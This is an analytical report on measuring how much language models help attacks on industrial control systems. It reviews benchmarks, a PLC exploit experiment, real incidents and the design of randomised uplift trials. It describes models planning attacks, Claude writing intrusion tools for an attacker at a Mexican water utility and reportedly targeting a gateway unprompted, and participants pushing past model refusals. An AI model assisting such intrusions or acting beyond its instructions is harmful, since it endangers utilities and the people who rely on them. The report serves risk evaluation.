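Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether models could plan an attack, without having them carry one out. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a given objective.

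Three of the ten models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, the best from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

Frenos did not name the models, which makes these figures very hard to interpret. Three frontier models unexpectedly did worse than an open-weight model, possibly because they planned poorly or refused some requests on safety grounds. The difference matters for risk, because an attacker might get around a refusal or switch to another model. Readers also can't check whether the models that scored 90% are publicly available, or repeat the test when new versions appear.

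A plan is also easier to produce than an attack, because a plan that looks complete can fail at the first device that behaves differently from its description. In CritBench, for example, some agents found the right device and then tried to change a value that the device only reports. The Frenos models worked from information about the target, so that test did not measure whether they could decode a protocol.

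The scores might also be too low. Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple scaffold and that a more capable one could have helped the models. CritBench suggests the effect could be large, though its tools helped with sending messages, which no model in the Frenos test had to do.

In 2025, an AI agent competed against people in a 48-hour contest to solve puzzles about simulated industrial systems. Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the contest, and more than 1,000 teams entered. *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a paper by Alias Robotics, describes how the agent, CAI, performed with the model alias1, both of which Alias Robotics made.

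CAI solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and finished sixth, with 18,900 points. It reached 10,000 points after 5.4 hours, averaging 1,846 points an hour. The top five human teams averaged 1,347 points an hour to the same mark, which corresponds to about 7.4 hours. CAI briefly held first place between the seventh and eighth hours.

The agent then slowed down, presumably because it had already solved most of the easier puzzles, and earned its other 8,900 points over the rest of its first 24 hours. Alias Robotics paused it halfway through the contest, so its final position understates what it might have achieved with the full 48 hours. The top three human teams each solved 33 puzzles, including an especially hard program worth 1,000 points that no other team completed.

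Alias Robotics calls CAI's operation fully automated in one place and refers to "minimal" human intervention in another. The difference could be important because a single hint from an expert at the right moment can save an agent hours of work, and the company does not describe what its people did. It says the exercise cost €1.44 but does not explain what that includes.

Alias Robotics states that CAI reverse-engineered proprietary industrial protocols by inspecting traffic, which is what an outsider with only a recording would have to do. No other sponsor in this group of tests explicitly reports success with undocumented protocols. Alias Robotics gives no example, accuracy figure or number of puzzles, and the protocols it names (Modbus, DNP3, IEC 61850 and OPC UA) all have public specifications.

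Even with those details, decoding would be easier in a contest than on a real system, because organisers design each puzzle and choose the recording so that a competitor can find the answer within the time limit. An afternoon's traffic from a real waterworks may not contain enough information to identify the tank level.

The human teams are also an imperfect baseline for measuring uplift. Comparing an agent with them shows that it could keep up with skilled people who entered an industrial security contest. The attacker of most concern knows much less about industrial systems than those contestants, and might have solved few of the puzzles alone.

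### A physical controller

In most of these tests, an agent's mistakes only waste time. Mistakes on real hardware can have other consequences, as the security company Forescout showed in an experiment published in September 2026. Its researchers tested whether Claude could adapt an existing attack program that worked on one model of PLC to a similar model from the same manufacturer.

The task was narrow, and Claude had a lot to start from. Forescout had discovered the flaw in earlier research and written the working program for the first PLC. It gave Claude that program, the second PLC's firmware and a physical device for testing. Claude could also use professional software for analysing firmware. Few attackers would start with all of this, and those who did would probably be experts themselves.

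Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied extra analysis of the firmware and pointed it to the relevant part of the code. Before it found the problem, it followed false leads, analysed irrelevant code and ran out of context in several sessions. Forescout switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 partway through.

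The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. These figures exclude the cost of the researcher's time and the earlier sessions, in which Claude confirmed that the second PLC had the flaw. After overcoming the main obstacle, Claude went from a program that did nothing to two working demonstrations in 12 minutes.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the program, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the PLC. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the device. It says this is true for now, but expects the need for expert help to fall.

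On that assessment, the uplift for this expert was zero or negative. The experiment does not show what the uplift would be for a novice, who would have more to gain from the model but could not have given it the help it needed. The answer also depends on how an evaluator counts that help. A destroyed PLC is a failure for a manufacturer's engineer, but it might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump.

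Claude mostly lacked knowledge of low-level software, particularly how a small computer uses its memory. The task did not depend on what the PLC might control. The experiment also did not test the decoding of an undocumented protocol, because the flaw was in how the device handled a published one. It did involve closed firmware, which SEMPRE's tests avoided, and Forescout's experience suggests that program-based decoding could be much harder on a real device.

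Booz Allen's agents moved equipment within minutes, while another company's agents needed days and an expert to run a small program on a PLC. The two tasks may have had little in common. Forescout points out that attackers often don't need a software flaw, because they can operate a PLC through the same protocols its engineers use. If Booz Allen's agents took that easier route, both results are plausible.

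The models in Forescout's experiment are also no longer the strongest. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models released later exceeded that trend. Those tasks included reverse engineering but were not industrial. A late-2026 model would probably need less help than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment.

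### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

The results range from 30% on Cooling Tower to 100% in Booz Allen's laboratory, but the table shows why these differences can't be treated as differences in ability.

| Test | What counted as success | What the agent started with | Main result | Undocumented protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench, live tasks | A correct answer or device state | Protocol tools | 98.1% for GPT-5.1 | No |
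| Cooling Tower | All seven steps of an attack | Access to an undefended network | 3 of 10 attempts | Not specified |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | The objectives of eight scenarios | A breach at the network's edge, in the timed result | Every objective | Unclear |
| Frenos | A complete attack plan | Information about the target | About 90% for three of ten models | No decoding involved |
| Dragos contest | Solved puzzles | Puzzles with findable answers | 32 of 34 | Reported, without details |
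| Forescout | A working program on a PLC | A program for a similar PLC, and an expert | One success and one destroyed PLC | No |

The simplest problem is that the scores count different things. CritBench gives credit for each short task, while an agent completes Cooling Tower only if it gets through all seven steps. Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of completing each step, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing all seven is

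p⁷.

An agent that completes the whole sequence 30% of the time would then have a p of about 0.84, so it could score 84% on a test that graded the steps separately and 30% on one that required all of them. By the same calculation, GPT-5.1's 98.1% on the live tasks would become 87% over seven tasks in a row, and its 60.1% without tools would become 3%. These figures only illustrate how much a score depends on whether a test grades single steps or whole sequences, because real steps are neither equally hard nor independent. GPT-5.5's trouble with the IT part of Cooling Tower suggests that one step can stop an agent completely.

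Tests also differ in how much help they give an agent, and evaluators disagree about how much it should get. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation seriously understates the risk, because an attacker will combine a model with tools and let it act on its own. Yet the firm's Cyber Weapon Index gives every model an attacker's computer with no list of tools and no additional scaffold. A bare set-up makes it easier to compare models, while a well-equipped one is closer to what a capable attacker would use. Both are reasonable, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

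The index in Booz Allen (2026) covers corporate networks, not OT. It averages two scores, one for how far a model gets in an attack and one for how well it finds flaws in compiled software. A model that is excellent at the first and poor at the second can have the same index as a model that is mediocre at both, so the average is the wrong figure to use when an attacker needs only one of these abilities.

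Safeguards can lower a model's score regardless of its skill. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, so its results show what the models can do when they don't refuse. Booz Allen left them in place where it had no special access, and reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, so a low attack score for those models reflects their developers' restrictions. Both kinds of result are useful, but an evaluator has to know whether a score measures a model's ability or what an ordinary user can get from it.

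Even when tests produce clear scores, a model that does well on one kind of task may not do well on another. In Spence and colleagues' test with an invented network protocol, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were almost level. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run. The comparison is rough because the models had their safeguards in the first test but not in the second. Still, their similar scores at decoding a protocol gave no reason to expect such different results on a full network.

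Comparisons within a single test are more reliable if only one thing changes. Both Mythos Preview checkpoints were tested on the same range, so the later one's success on Cooling Tower is some evidence of a real improvement. CritBench tested its five models on the same tasks with and without CritLayer, so GPT-5.1's gain of 38 points is easier to interpret than either of its two scores alone.

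## Is specialist knowledge what limits real attacks?

A common view is that many people can break into a network, but few know enough about industrial machinery to damage it. If that is right, a model that supplies the missing knowledge could make attacks much more likely. If attackers already have the knowledge, or can do without it, the model adds little. Laboratory tests of agents measure what a model can do, so they can't show what has been stopping attackers.

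Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes the plainest case that specialist knowledge limits real attacks. It argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowledge of which command will destroy the machine is scarce.

### The food plant and ZionSiphon

The argument draws on Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company's industrial team. Two of its cases are useful to compare because one attacker seems to have understood its target very well and the other hardly at all.

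In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food plant where the cold rooms were warming up. They expected a mechanical fault but found that somebody had reprogrammed the controllers. Profero, the security company that handled the response, blames a group called Cyber Isnaad Front, which it believes the Iranian state directs.

According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, the plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only settings such as target temperatures and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the controller's configuration and left the system in a state that destroyed three compressors. The repairs took most of a week.

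This is the best evidence for the premise, because the attacker had control of both systems and the extra damage came from how they used it. They ran no malware on the controllers and had no protocol to decode, since the equipment's ordinary functions were enough. The equipment therefore supplied the message layout and field meaning, and probably much of the point map, because a controller's settings usually have names. It did not supply the process knowledge. (By erasing the configuration, the attacker also took the point map away from the plant's own engineers, who had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild it.)

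Investigators inferred the attacker's expertise from the damage, which is somewhat weak evidence on its own because someone who changed enough settings at random might have broken a compressor too. But this attacker also altered the protective limits and locked the engineers out of the central controller, which looks more like planning than luck.

ZionSiphon is malware written to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace reported in April 2026 that a faulty location check makes the program delete itself before doing anything. Darktrace thought a working version could cause significant damage by raising chlorine levels and water pressure.

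Dragos disagrees, arguing in *ZionSiphon* that correcting the location check would achieve little because the rest of the program is also wrong. It looks for files and programs that do not exist at any desalination plant, and Dragos believes a language model made them up. To produce something that worked, the developers would have to study desalination and then the particular plant, which Dragos expects would take months and probably require a break-in to collect information.

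*ZionSiphon*, by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, explains what the program lacked. It tries to guess what a Modbus register means from the size of the number in it, which is hopeless without a point map. The developers also seem to have assumed that a chemical pump will deliver any dose it is told to. Nozomi Networks points out that a pump built to add 2 parts per million can't suddenly add 1,000, and that a plant also has safety systems and operators. By contrast, Industroyer2, an earlier piece of industrial malware, came with settings prepared for its specific target.

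So the developers lacked both the point map and process knowledge, but they also made ordinary programming mistakes, which weakens the case that a lack of industrial knowledge stopped them. Help Net Security describes the routine that spreads ZionSiphon on USB drives as the only component that works, but Dragos found errors there too. The developers also may not have meant the program to work. Nozomi Networks suspects it is a mock-up, and DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) raises the possibility of a psychological operation.

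If a language model did write ZionSiphon, having a model was not enough for its developers. A model from late 2026 would probably write better Modbus code and describe desalination better. It still couldn't provide the correct register list for a particular plant unless someone had published or supplied information from that plant.

Fast16, the oldest malware in Kaspersky's review, required the most process knowledge. It dates from 2005 and introduced small errors into engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions. Its developers needed a rare understanding of weapons physics but no knowledge of industrial protocols, because the program never communicated with industrial equipment.

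### When attackers had to learn a closed protocol

Triton, also known as TRISIS, is the standard example of an attack in which decoding was a real obstacle. Attackers used this malware against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Dragos describes it as the first malware to target a plant's separate safety system.

The safety controllers used TriStation, a proprietary protocol. FireEye, the security company that investigated, noted in December 2017 that the protocol had no public documentation and inferred that the attackers had reverse-engineered it themselves. They also seemed to have tested their tool beforehand, which would have required hardware and software that few people can get. Even then, some of the controllers entered a safe state and shut the plant down. The shutdown, which FireEye thought the attackers had caused by accident, led to their discovery.

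Triton shows that a closed protocol does not stop a patient, well-funded team. It may stop nearly everyone else, and a model that could decode such a protocol would help those attackers most. But besides decoding the protocol, the Triton team had to get into the plant and obtain equipment for testing.

A smaller attack in April 2026 also required some decoding. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a student in Taiwan who stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. The radio standard, TETRA, is public, but the student lacked this railway's own settings, a gap that resembles a missing point map more than an unknown message layout. The student worked out some of the settings from radio traffic and got others from an accomplice. The railway had apparently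 not changed them in 19 years.

### Attacks that needed no decoding

Most recent attacks on industrial equipment look nothing like Triton. In October 2026, attackers changed the temperatures of refrigerators in French supermarkets through controllers exposed to the internet. French prosecutors counted about 700 victims (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). A similar attack on 2 November forced stores in eight countries to throw away large amounts of food (AsiaOne, 2026, *European supermarkets rush to patch vulnerabilities after region-wide fridge hack*).

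This is strong evidence against the premise. People don't need engineering training to know that food spoils in a warm refrigerator. The attackers had to deal with several brands of controller, but these were built to let people change the temperature remotely. Nobody has identified the attackers, so we can only guess what they knew and whether they used AI.

The attacks on the Israeli food plant and the supermarkets both involved refrigeration. At the plant, process knowledge allowed the attacker to destroy expensive machinery. The supermarket attackers showed no obvious sign of such knowledge, yet they spoiled food at hundreds of sites, and the total cost could easily be higher than at the plant.

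Attackers can also avoid decoding a protocol by using ordinary vendor software. Since at least March 2026, attackers who US agencies believe are affiliated with Iran have connected to exposed Rockwell Automation PLCs in US water, energy and government facilities. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that they used the manufacturer's own configuration software, which already handles the protocol. They altered the data on operators' screens and copied the PLCs' project files. A project file contains the controller's program, often with a name for each signal, so the copied files could also give the attackers much of the point map.

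Several other attackers needed even less specialist knowledge. Intruders reached gauges on US fuel storage tanks that were online without passwords and made them display false levels, though officials reported no physical damage. In 2025, attackers got into water treatment facilities in five Polish towns and in some cases changed the equipment's settings.

In January 2024, attackers used malware called FrostyGoop to send unauthorised Modbus commands to heating controllers in Ukraine. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days in sub-zero temperatures, according to the security training organisation SANS. The attackers didn't have to work out the message layout, because Modbus is public. They may still have had to learn what the registers in these controllers meant, which they could have looked up in a manual.

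An attacker who breaks into a company's office systems can stop its factories without touching the controllers or having any of the four kinds of industrial knowledge. Mackay Sugar, an Australian producer, had to halt milling in June 2026 after intruders got into its office systems, and its three mills were not all running again until 26 June. A ransomware group, which locks or steals a company's data and demands payment, claimed responsibility.

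Evgeny Goncharov, the head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, says in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* that attackers are realising that targeting OT "is not rocket science". This is compatible with his team's review, which describes attackers as clumsy, because stopping a plant could be easy even if wrecking one in a chosen way is hard. Goncharov was explaining costly factory shutdowns, while the review's description applies to attempts to tamper with control systems, which are a small part of the incidents it covers.

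### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that unknown attackers were using AI to write scripts to attack Siemens PLCs. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that pose as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The attackers relied on public information, known weaknesses and an open-source library for S7comm, the Siemens protocol.

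Judging by Xu and colleagues' test, an attacker who had to decode S7comm from scratch with BinPRE would have made almost no progress. These attackers did not have to, because other programmers had decoded the protocol years earlier and published their work, so the difficulty of decoding it was no barrier.

The agencies believe that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop working scripts. If they are right, AI is supplying coding skill, among other things, and the premise that such skill is plentiful is wrong. But the advisory doesn't quantify the reduction or compare attackers who use AI with those who don't. Siemens has said that the advisory contains no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie.

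The attackers' next steps fit the premise better. They used their access to read data from the controllers, and the agencies think they wanted to understand the target sites before trying to disrupt them. If the agencies are right, the attackers could already communicate with the PLCs but still lacked the point map, process knowledge or both. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

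### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case of an attacker using a language model near industrial equipment comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into a series of Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

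Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude wrote the main program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and revised it as parts failed. Dragos found that the techniques were already publicly known, but thought that AI had reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

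The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control equipment and the office network. The attacker had shown no interest in OT and had given Claude no information about it, but Claude recognised what the gateway was for, rated it as a valuable target and researched the manufacturer's documentation.

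The gateway's web page required a single password. Claude prepared lists of likely passwords and ran an automated attempt to guess it, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

People have drawn quite different conclusions from these facts, and even Dragos's two accounts differ in emphasis. *AI in the Breach* warns against hype and concludes that current models provide no novel OT capabilities, though they make industrial systems more visible to intruders. The page introducing Dragos's full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, is more dramatic, stating that the attacker had no meaningful OT knowledge and that "The AI provided it."

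Help Net Security goes further and presents Monterrey as the point where the knowledge gap starts to close. In its view, a model that can explain why a gateway matters supplies the knowledge whose absence has kept such attacks rare. Kaspersky ICS CERT is more cautious. It calls the attempt tentative and unsuccessful, and expects models to become a serious source of industrial knowledge for attackers later.

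The cautious readings fit the evidence better. Recognising a gateway is useful, but it isn't any of the four kinds of missing knowledge. Claude did not decode a message, work out what a register meant or explain how to damage a pump, and the attack ended before any of this could matter. Help Net Security itself argues that what is scarce is the kind of engineering knowledge used to destroy the compressors in Israel, and the Monterrey attack did not test whether Claude could supply it.

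Claude helped by drawing the attacker's attention to the equipment. This could still be important because, as Dragos points out, far more criminals break into office networks than look for industrial systems. It is hard to judge how much Claude added. Without it, the attacker might have overlooked the gateway, or might have searched for the product's name online and learned the same thing in a minute. Dragos estimates that this kind of exploration normally takes considerably longer than the few hours it took here, but there was no attacker without a model to compare against.

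It is also unclear how independently Claude acted. According to the page introducing the full report, Claude identified the target and began developing a way in without being asked. Help Net Security writes that the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway. Both accounts could be true of different stages, and the difference matters for judging whether an attacker with no interest in OT would have ended up targeting it anyway.

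### Access, intent and restraint

A password stopped the Monterrey attacker. Access was also the obstacle at a Swedish thermal power plant, where the government credits built-in security protection with defeating an attack in 2025. The supermarkets' controllers, the fuel gauges and the Rockwell PLCs were all reachable from the internet. In these cases, the equipment's exposure seems to predict the outcome better than the attacker's knowledge does.

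People who can reach a device don't always try to change it. A Cato Networks study, cited by Help Net Security, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus registers between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses. The attempts to write to registers came from a single machine. The people running the other machines may not have known what to write, which would fit the premise that specialist knowledge limits attacks. But many of them may have been researchers or companies mapping the internet, with no wish to change anything.

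Some attackers do want to cause damage. The *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team, describes attacks on the country's energy sector on 29 December 2025 as purely destructive. The same day, an attack on a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people shut down a steam turbine, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

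Fear of retaliation is the hardest of these limits to study. A government that could damage American waterworks but expects the United States to retaliate might set up access and then wait. The public would see the same thing if that government did not know how to cause damage. The activity against Siemens PLCs fits either explanation, and TechInformed notes that the advisory does not attribute it to any country.

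Some indirect evidence suggests that restraint matters. The attacks with the clearest physical effects in Ukraine, Israel and Poland took place during wars or severe political tension. Industrial knowledge did not become more common in those places, so a greater willingness to attack is the more likely explanation. The supermarket attacks fit this pattern less well, though nobody knows who carried them out or why.

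### Which knowledge is scarce in which attack?

The claim that specialist knowledge limits real attacks is too broad, because different attacks need different things. In the table, "supplied" means that the attackers probably got what they needed from the equipment, published documents or existing software.

| Type of attack | Example | Layout and meaning | Point map | Process knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
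| Stopping production through office computers | Mackay Sugar | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Changing obvious settings on exposed equipment | European supermarkets | Supplied | Supplied | Little needed |
| Destroying chosen machinery by hand | Israeli food plant | Supplied | Largely supplied | Scarce |
| Sabotage by malware with no information from the site | ZionSiphon | Public, but badly used | Scarce | Scarce |
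| Attacking a closed safety system | Triton | Scarce | Unclear | Probably scarce |

Process knowledge appears scarce when an attacker wants to cause a particular kind of physical damage. The point map is hard to get for an attacker who has to prepare from outside, but much less so for one who can read the operators' screens or copy a project file. Most published tests of language models measure how well they work out message layout and field meaning, which were a serious obstacle only in Triton. A model much better at decoding would therefore have made little difference to most of these attacks.

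This conclusion rests on about a dozen incidents, and they are not a representative sample. Companies often don't disclose attacks, and CERT Polska notes that public reports rarely describe effects on physical equipment. Attacks through exposed controllers may dominate the record because they are easy to notice. A team that had decoded a closed fieldbus and was waiting to use it would not appear in the record. Dragos and Nozomi Networks sell industrial security products, so they have a commercial interest in how people see the threat, although both played down ZionSiphon.

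The larger problem is that incidents only involve people who tried. If lack of knowledge is an effective barrier, most of the people it stops will have given up early or never considered industrial targets, leaving nothing for an investigator to find. So although the public record can show that some attackers managed without specialist knowledge, we can't use it to estimate how many more there would be if everyone had it.

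## What should uplift be compared with?

A randomised trial counts the people who give up, whereas incident reports leave them out. Researchers recruit people who resemble a particular kind of attacker, choose at random who gets the model, and set everyone the same task. Uplift is the difference in success rate between the group with the model and the group without it. Both groups should have search engines, manuals and ordinary software, because an attacker without the model would have them too.

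Nobody appears to have published such a trial on industrial systems. The existing trials cover general computer security and biology, but an industrial trial would have many of the same problems.

### What should the control arm have?

Trials differ a lot in what they give the control arm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. Some studies limit the control arm to basic internet search, while others provide alternative software or human experts.

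For a task at the waterworks, giving the control arm only a search engine would be too little. If researchers withhold the Modbus specification, Wireshark or the manufacturer's manual, the measured uplift will include help that anyone could have found without the model.

Keeping AI out of the control arm is harder. Search engines now display AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that participants can use AI tools after hours. Hong and colleagues gave the control arm of their biology trial laptops that blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. People in that arm could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging. Even so, 4 of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

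Participants also know which group they are in. Someone who hoped for a chatbot and got a manual may try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in its cybersecurity tasks, and suggests that part of the benefit was motivation to keep going. A real attacker presumably already has a motive, so may not get that part of the benefit.

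Measured uplift can depend as much on the deadline as on the tools. RAND's participants had eight hours, and novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose that programmers need three days to learn enough from a waterworks' manuals, or one day with a model's help. A two-day trial would make the model look decisive, while a week-long trial would show an uplift close to zero. Some attackers will spend months on a target, so a trial should report results at more than one time.

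Whether the control arm should have no AI depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs an arm without it. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds to the models people can already use. But if developers compare each model only with its predecessor, five successive gains of 5 points would each look small, although they add up to 25. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this was a "boiling frog" problem. A trial could avoid it by including both kinds of control arm, but it would need more participants.

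### Who should take part?

The same model can help one group a lot and another hardly at all, because the groups lack different things. Novices lack both security skills and industrial knowledge. Security professionals who have never worked in industry can write code and navigate a network, but they don't know what would damage a pump. They most closely resemble the attacker of most concern. Control engineers without security training know how the plant behaves but may not know how to get into its network.

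Suppose a trial gives 40 people in each arm a task on a simulated waterworks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group (invented figures) | Without the model | With the model | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 25 points | About 7 to 43 |
| Control engineers | 24 of 40 (60%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 points | About −11 to 31 |

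The intervals come from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions. For the professionals, it gives

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = 0.25 ± 0.175,

or 7.5 to 42.5 points, which the table rounds outwards.

The model probably helped the professionals, although the size of the gain is very uncertain. The engineers' interval includes zero, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model helped them. But the interval also includes 25 points, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is useless to engineers.

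The trial doesn't even show that the professionals gained more. Their gain was 15 percentage points larger, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −12 to 42. The trial would need about 270 people in each of its four arms to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Pooling the two groups wouldn't help, because the combined rise, from 35% to 52.5%, wouldn't match the gain in either group.

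*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating a result together with the population, the task, the comparison and the study period. "The model raises success by 25 points" omits most of what determined the result. For the professionals, a fuller statement would add that they had no industrial experience, that the task was a simulation with a set deadline, and that the control arm had search, manuals and standard tools.

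Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide the two success rates:

U = success rate with the model / success rate without it.

This gives 3.5 for the professionals and about 1.2 for the engineers. A ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare studies that measure different things. But if nobody in the control arm succeeds, any success with the model makes U infinite. This would happen if none of 40 novices completed the task alone and 2 of 40 completed it with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. It could also be luck, because if the novices' true success rate without the model were 5%, a group of 40 would have no successes about 13% of the time. Reporting both success rates avoids the problem.

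Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and people with similar skills are hard to find and keep. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), an experiment on how skilled hackers behave, drew interest from 238 people for two groups, and 42 completed the two-day sessions. At that rate, a trial would need about 450 interested professionals to fill two arms of 40 people each. Control engineers may be even harder to recruit.

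Participants' experience with AI also matters. Someone at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of learning to use the tools. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to a trial arm. Even so, 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis, so the benefit the trial measured for these participants may be less than the models could offer.

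### Trials in cybersecurity

RAND's trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned, is the best model for an industrial trial, although its tasks involved networks, operating systems and software flaws. On the easiest of its three attack sequences, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder sequences with or without AI.

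The models' safeguards probably reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had no safety classifiers, so its result is closer to the uplift people could get if safeguards failed.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, also found that less skilled people gained more. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two unfamiliar programs did, with a language model for one program, chosen at random, and without it for the other. Of these trials, this one came closest to protocol decoding, because one of the programs was a server with a custom protocol.

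Basque and colleagues scored each person's understanding out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken. With a model, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07, an increase of 98% before rounding. The experts' average did not change significantly.

The novices' gain is less certain because the paper elsewhere gives their average without a model as 0.06. Allowing for rounding, a rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be an improvement of at most 36%. The 0.06 may be an average over both programs, but the paper describes it as the result without a model. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

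When everyone works both with and without the model, differences between people largely cancel out, so the trial needs fewer participants. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) used a similar design to test how well people repair software flaws, with web access in both conditions. This design would suit an industrial trial less well, because someone who has learned from a model how a waterworks runs can't forget it before working without the model, so the control rate would be too high.

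A contest run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box gave the opposite result for skill. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams were more productive with AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The contest compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not, but the organisers did not assign teams at random, so weak teams may have turned to AI because they were already struggling. Supervising an agent may also take more skill than asking a chatbot to explain something, in which case the results of the contest and the two trials could all be correct.

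Purpose-built tools can have much larger effects. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts check emails users reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, partly because the agent put the emails in a better order. Microsoft was testing its own product on a defensive task, so this figure is a poor guide to how much such tools would help attackers. But like CritBench's results, it is a reason to expect the tools around a model to affect uplift.

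### Lessons from biology

Laboratory work and industrial control both depend on hands-on knowledge that is hard to get from a manual, so the biology trials are useful for planning an industrial one. When Hong and colleagues designed their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the arm with models would complete the core tasks. Fewer than 7% of each arm did. At the control arm's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

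*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because one that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. Hong and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, where a task is so hard that few people finish even with help, and the trial has little to compare. Nobody knows how often security professionals would succeed at an industrial task without AI, so researchers would need a fairly large pilot to choose a task of suitable difficulty.

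Many earlier trials were too small to be informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial with 8 participants and a trial that divided 30 experts among three arms. Neither found clear evidence of uplift. With about ten people per arm, even a rise from 10% to 35% would usually go undetected.

Methodologists disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 before researchers claim a new effect. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.) Vaccaro and colleagues accept the more common threshold of 0.05 because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want a trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting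 the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

In the invented example, the professionals' gain has a p-value of about 0.007, which meets one threshold for an effect but not the other. If the true rates were 10% and 35%, about 100 professionals per arm would be enough to meet both. Running a larger trial seems better than arguing over the threshold after a small one.

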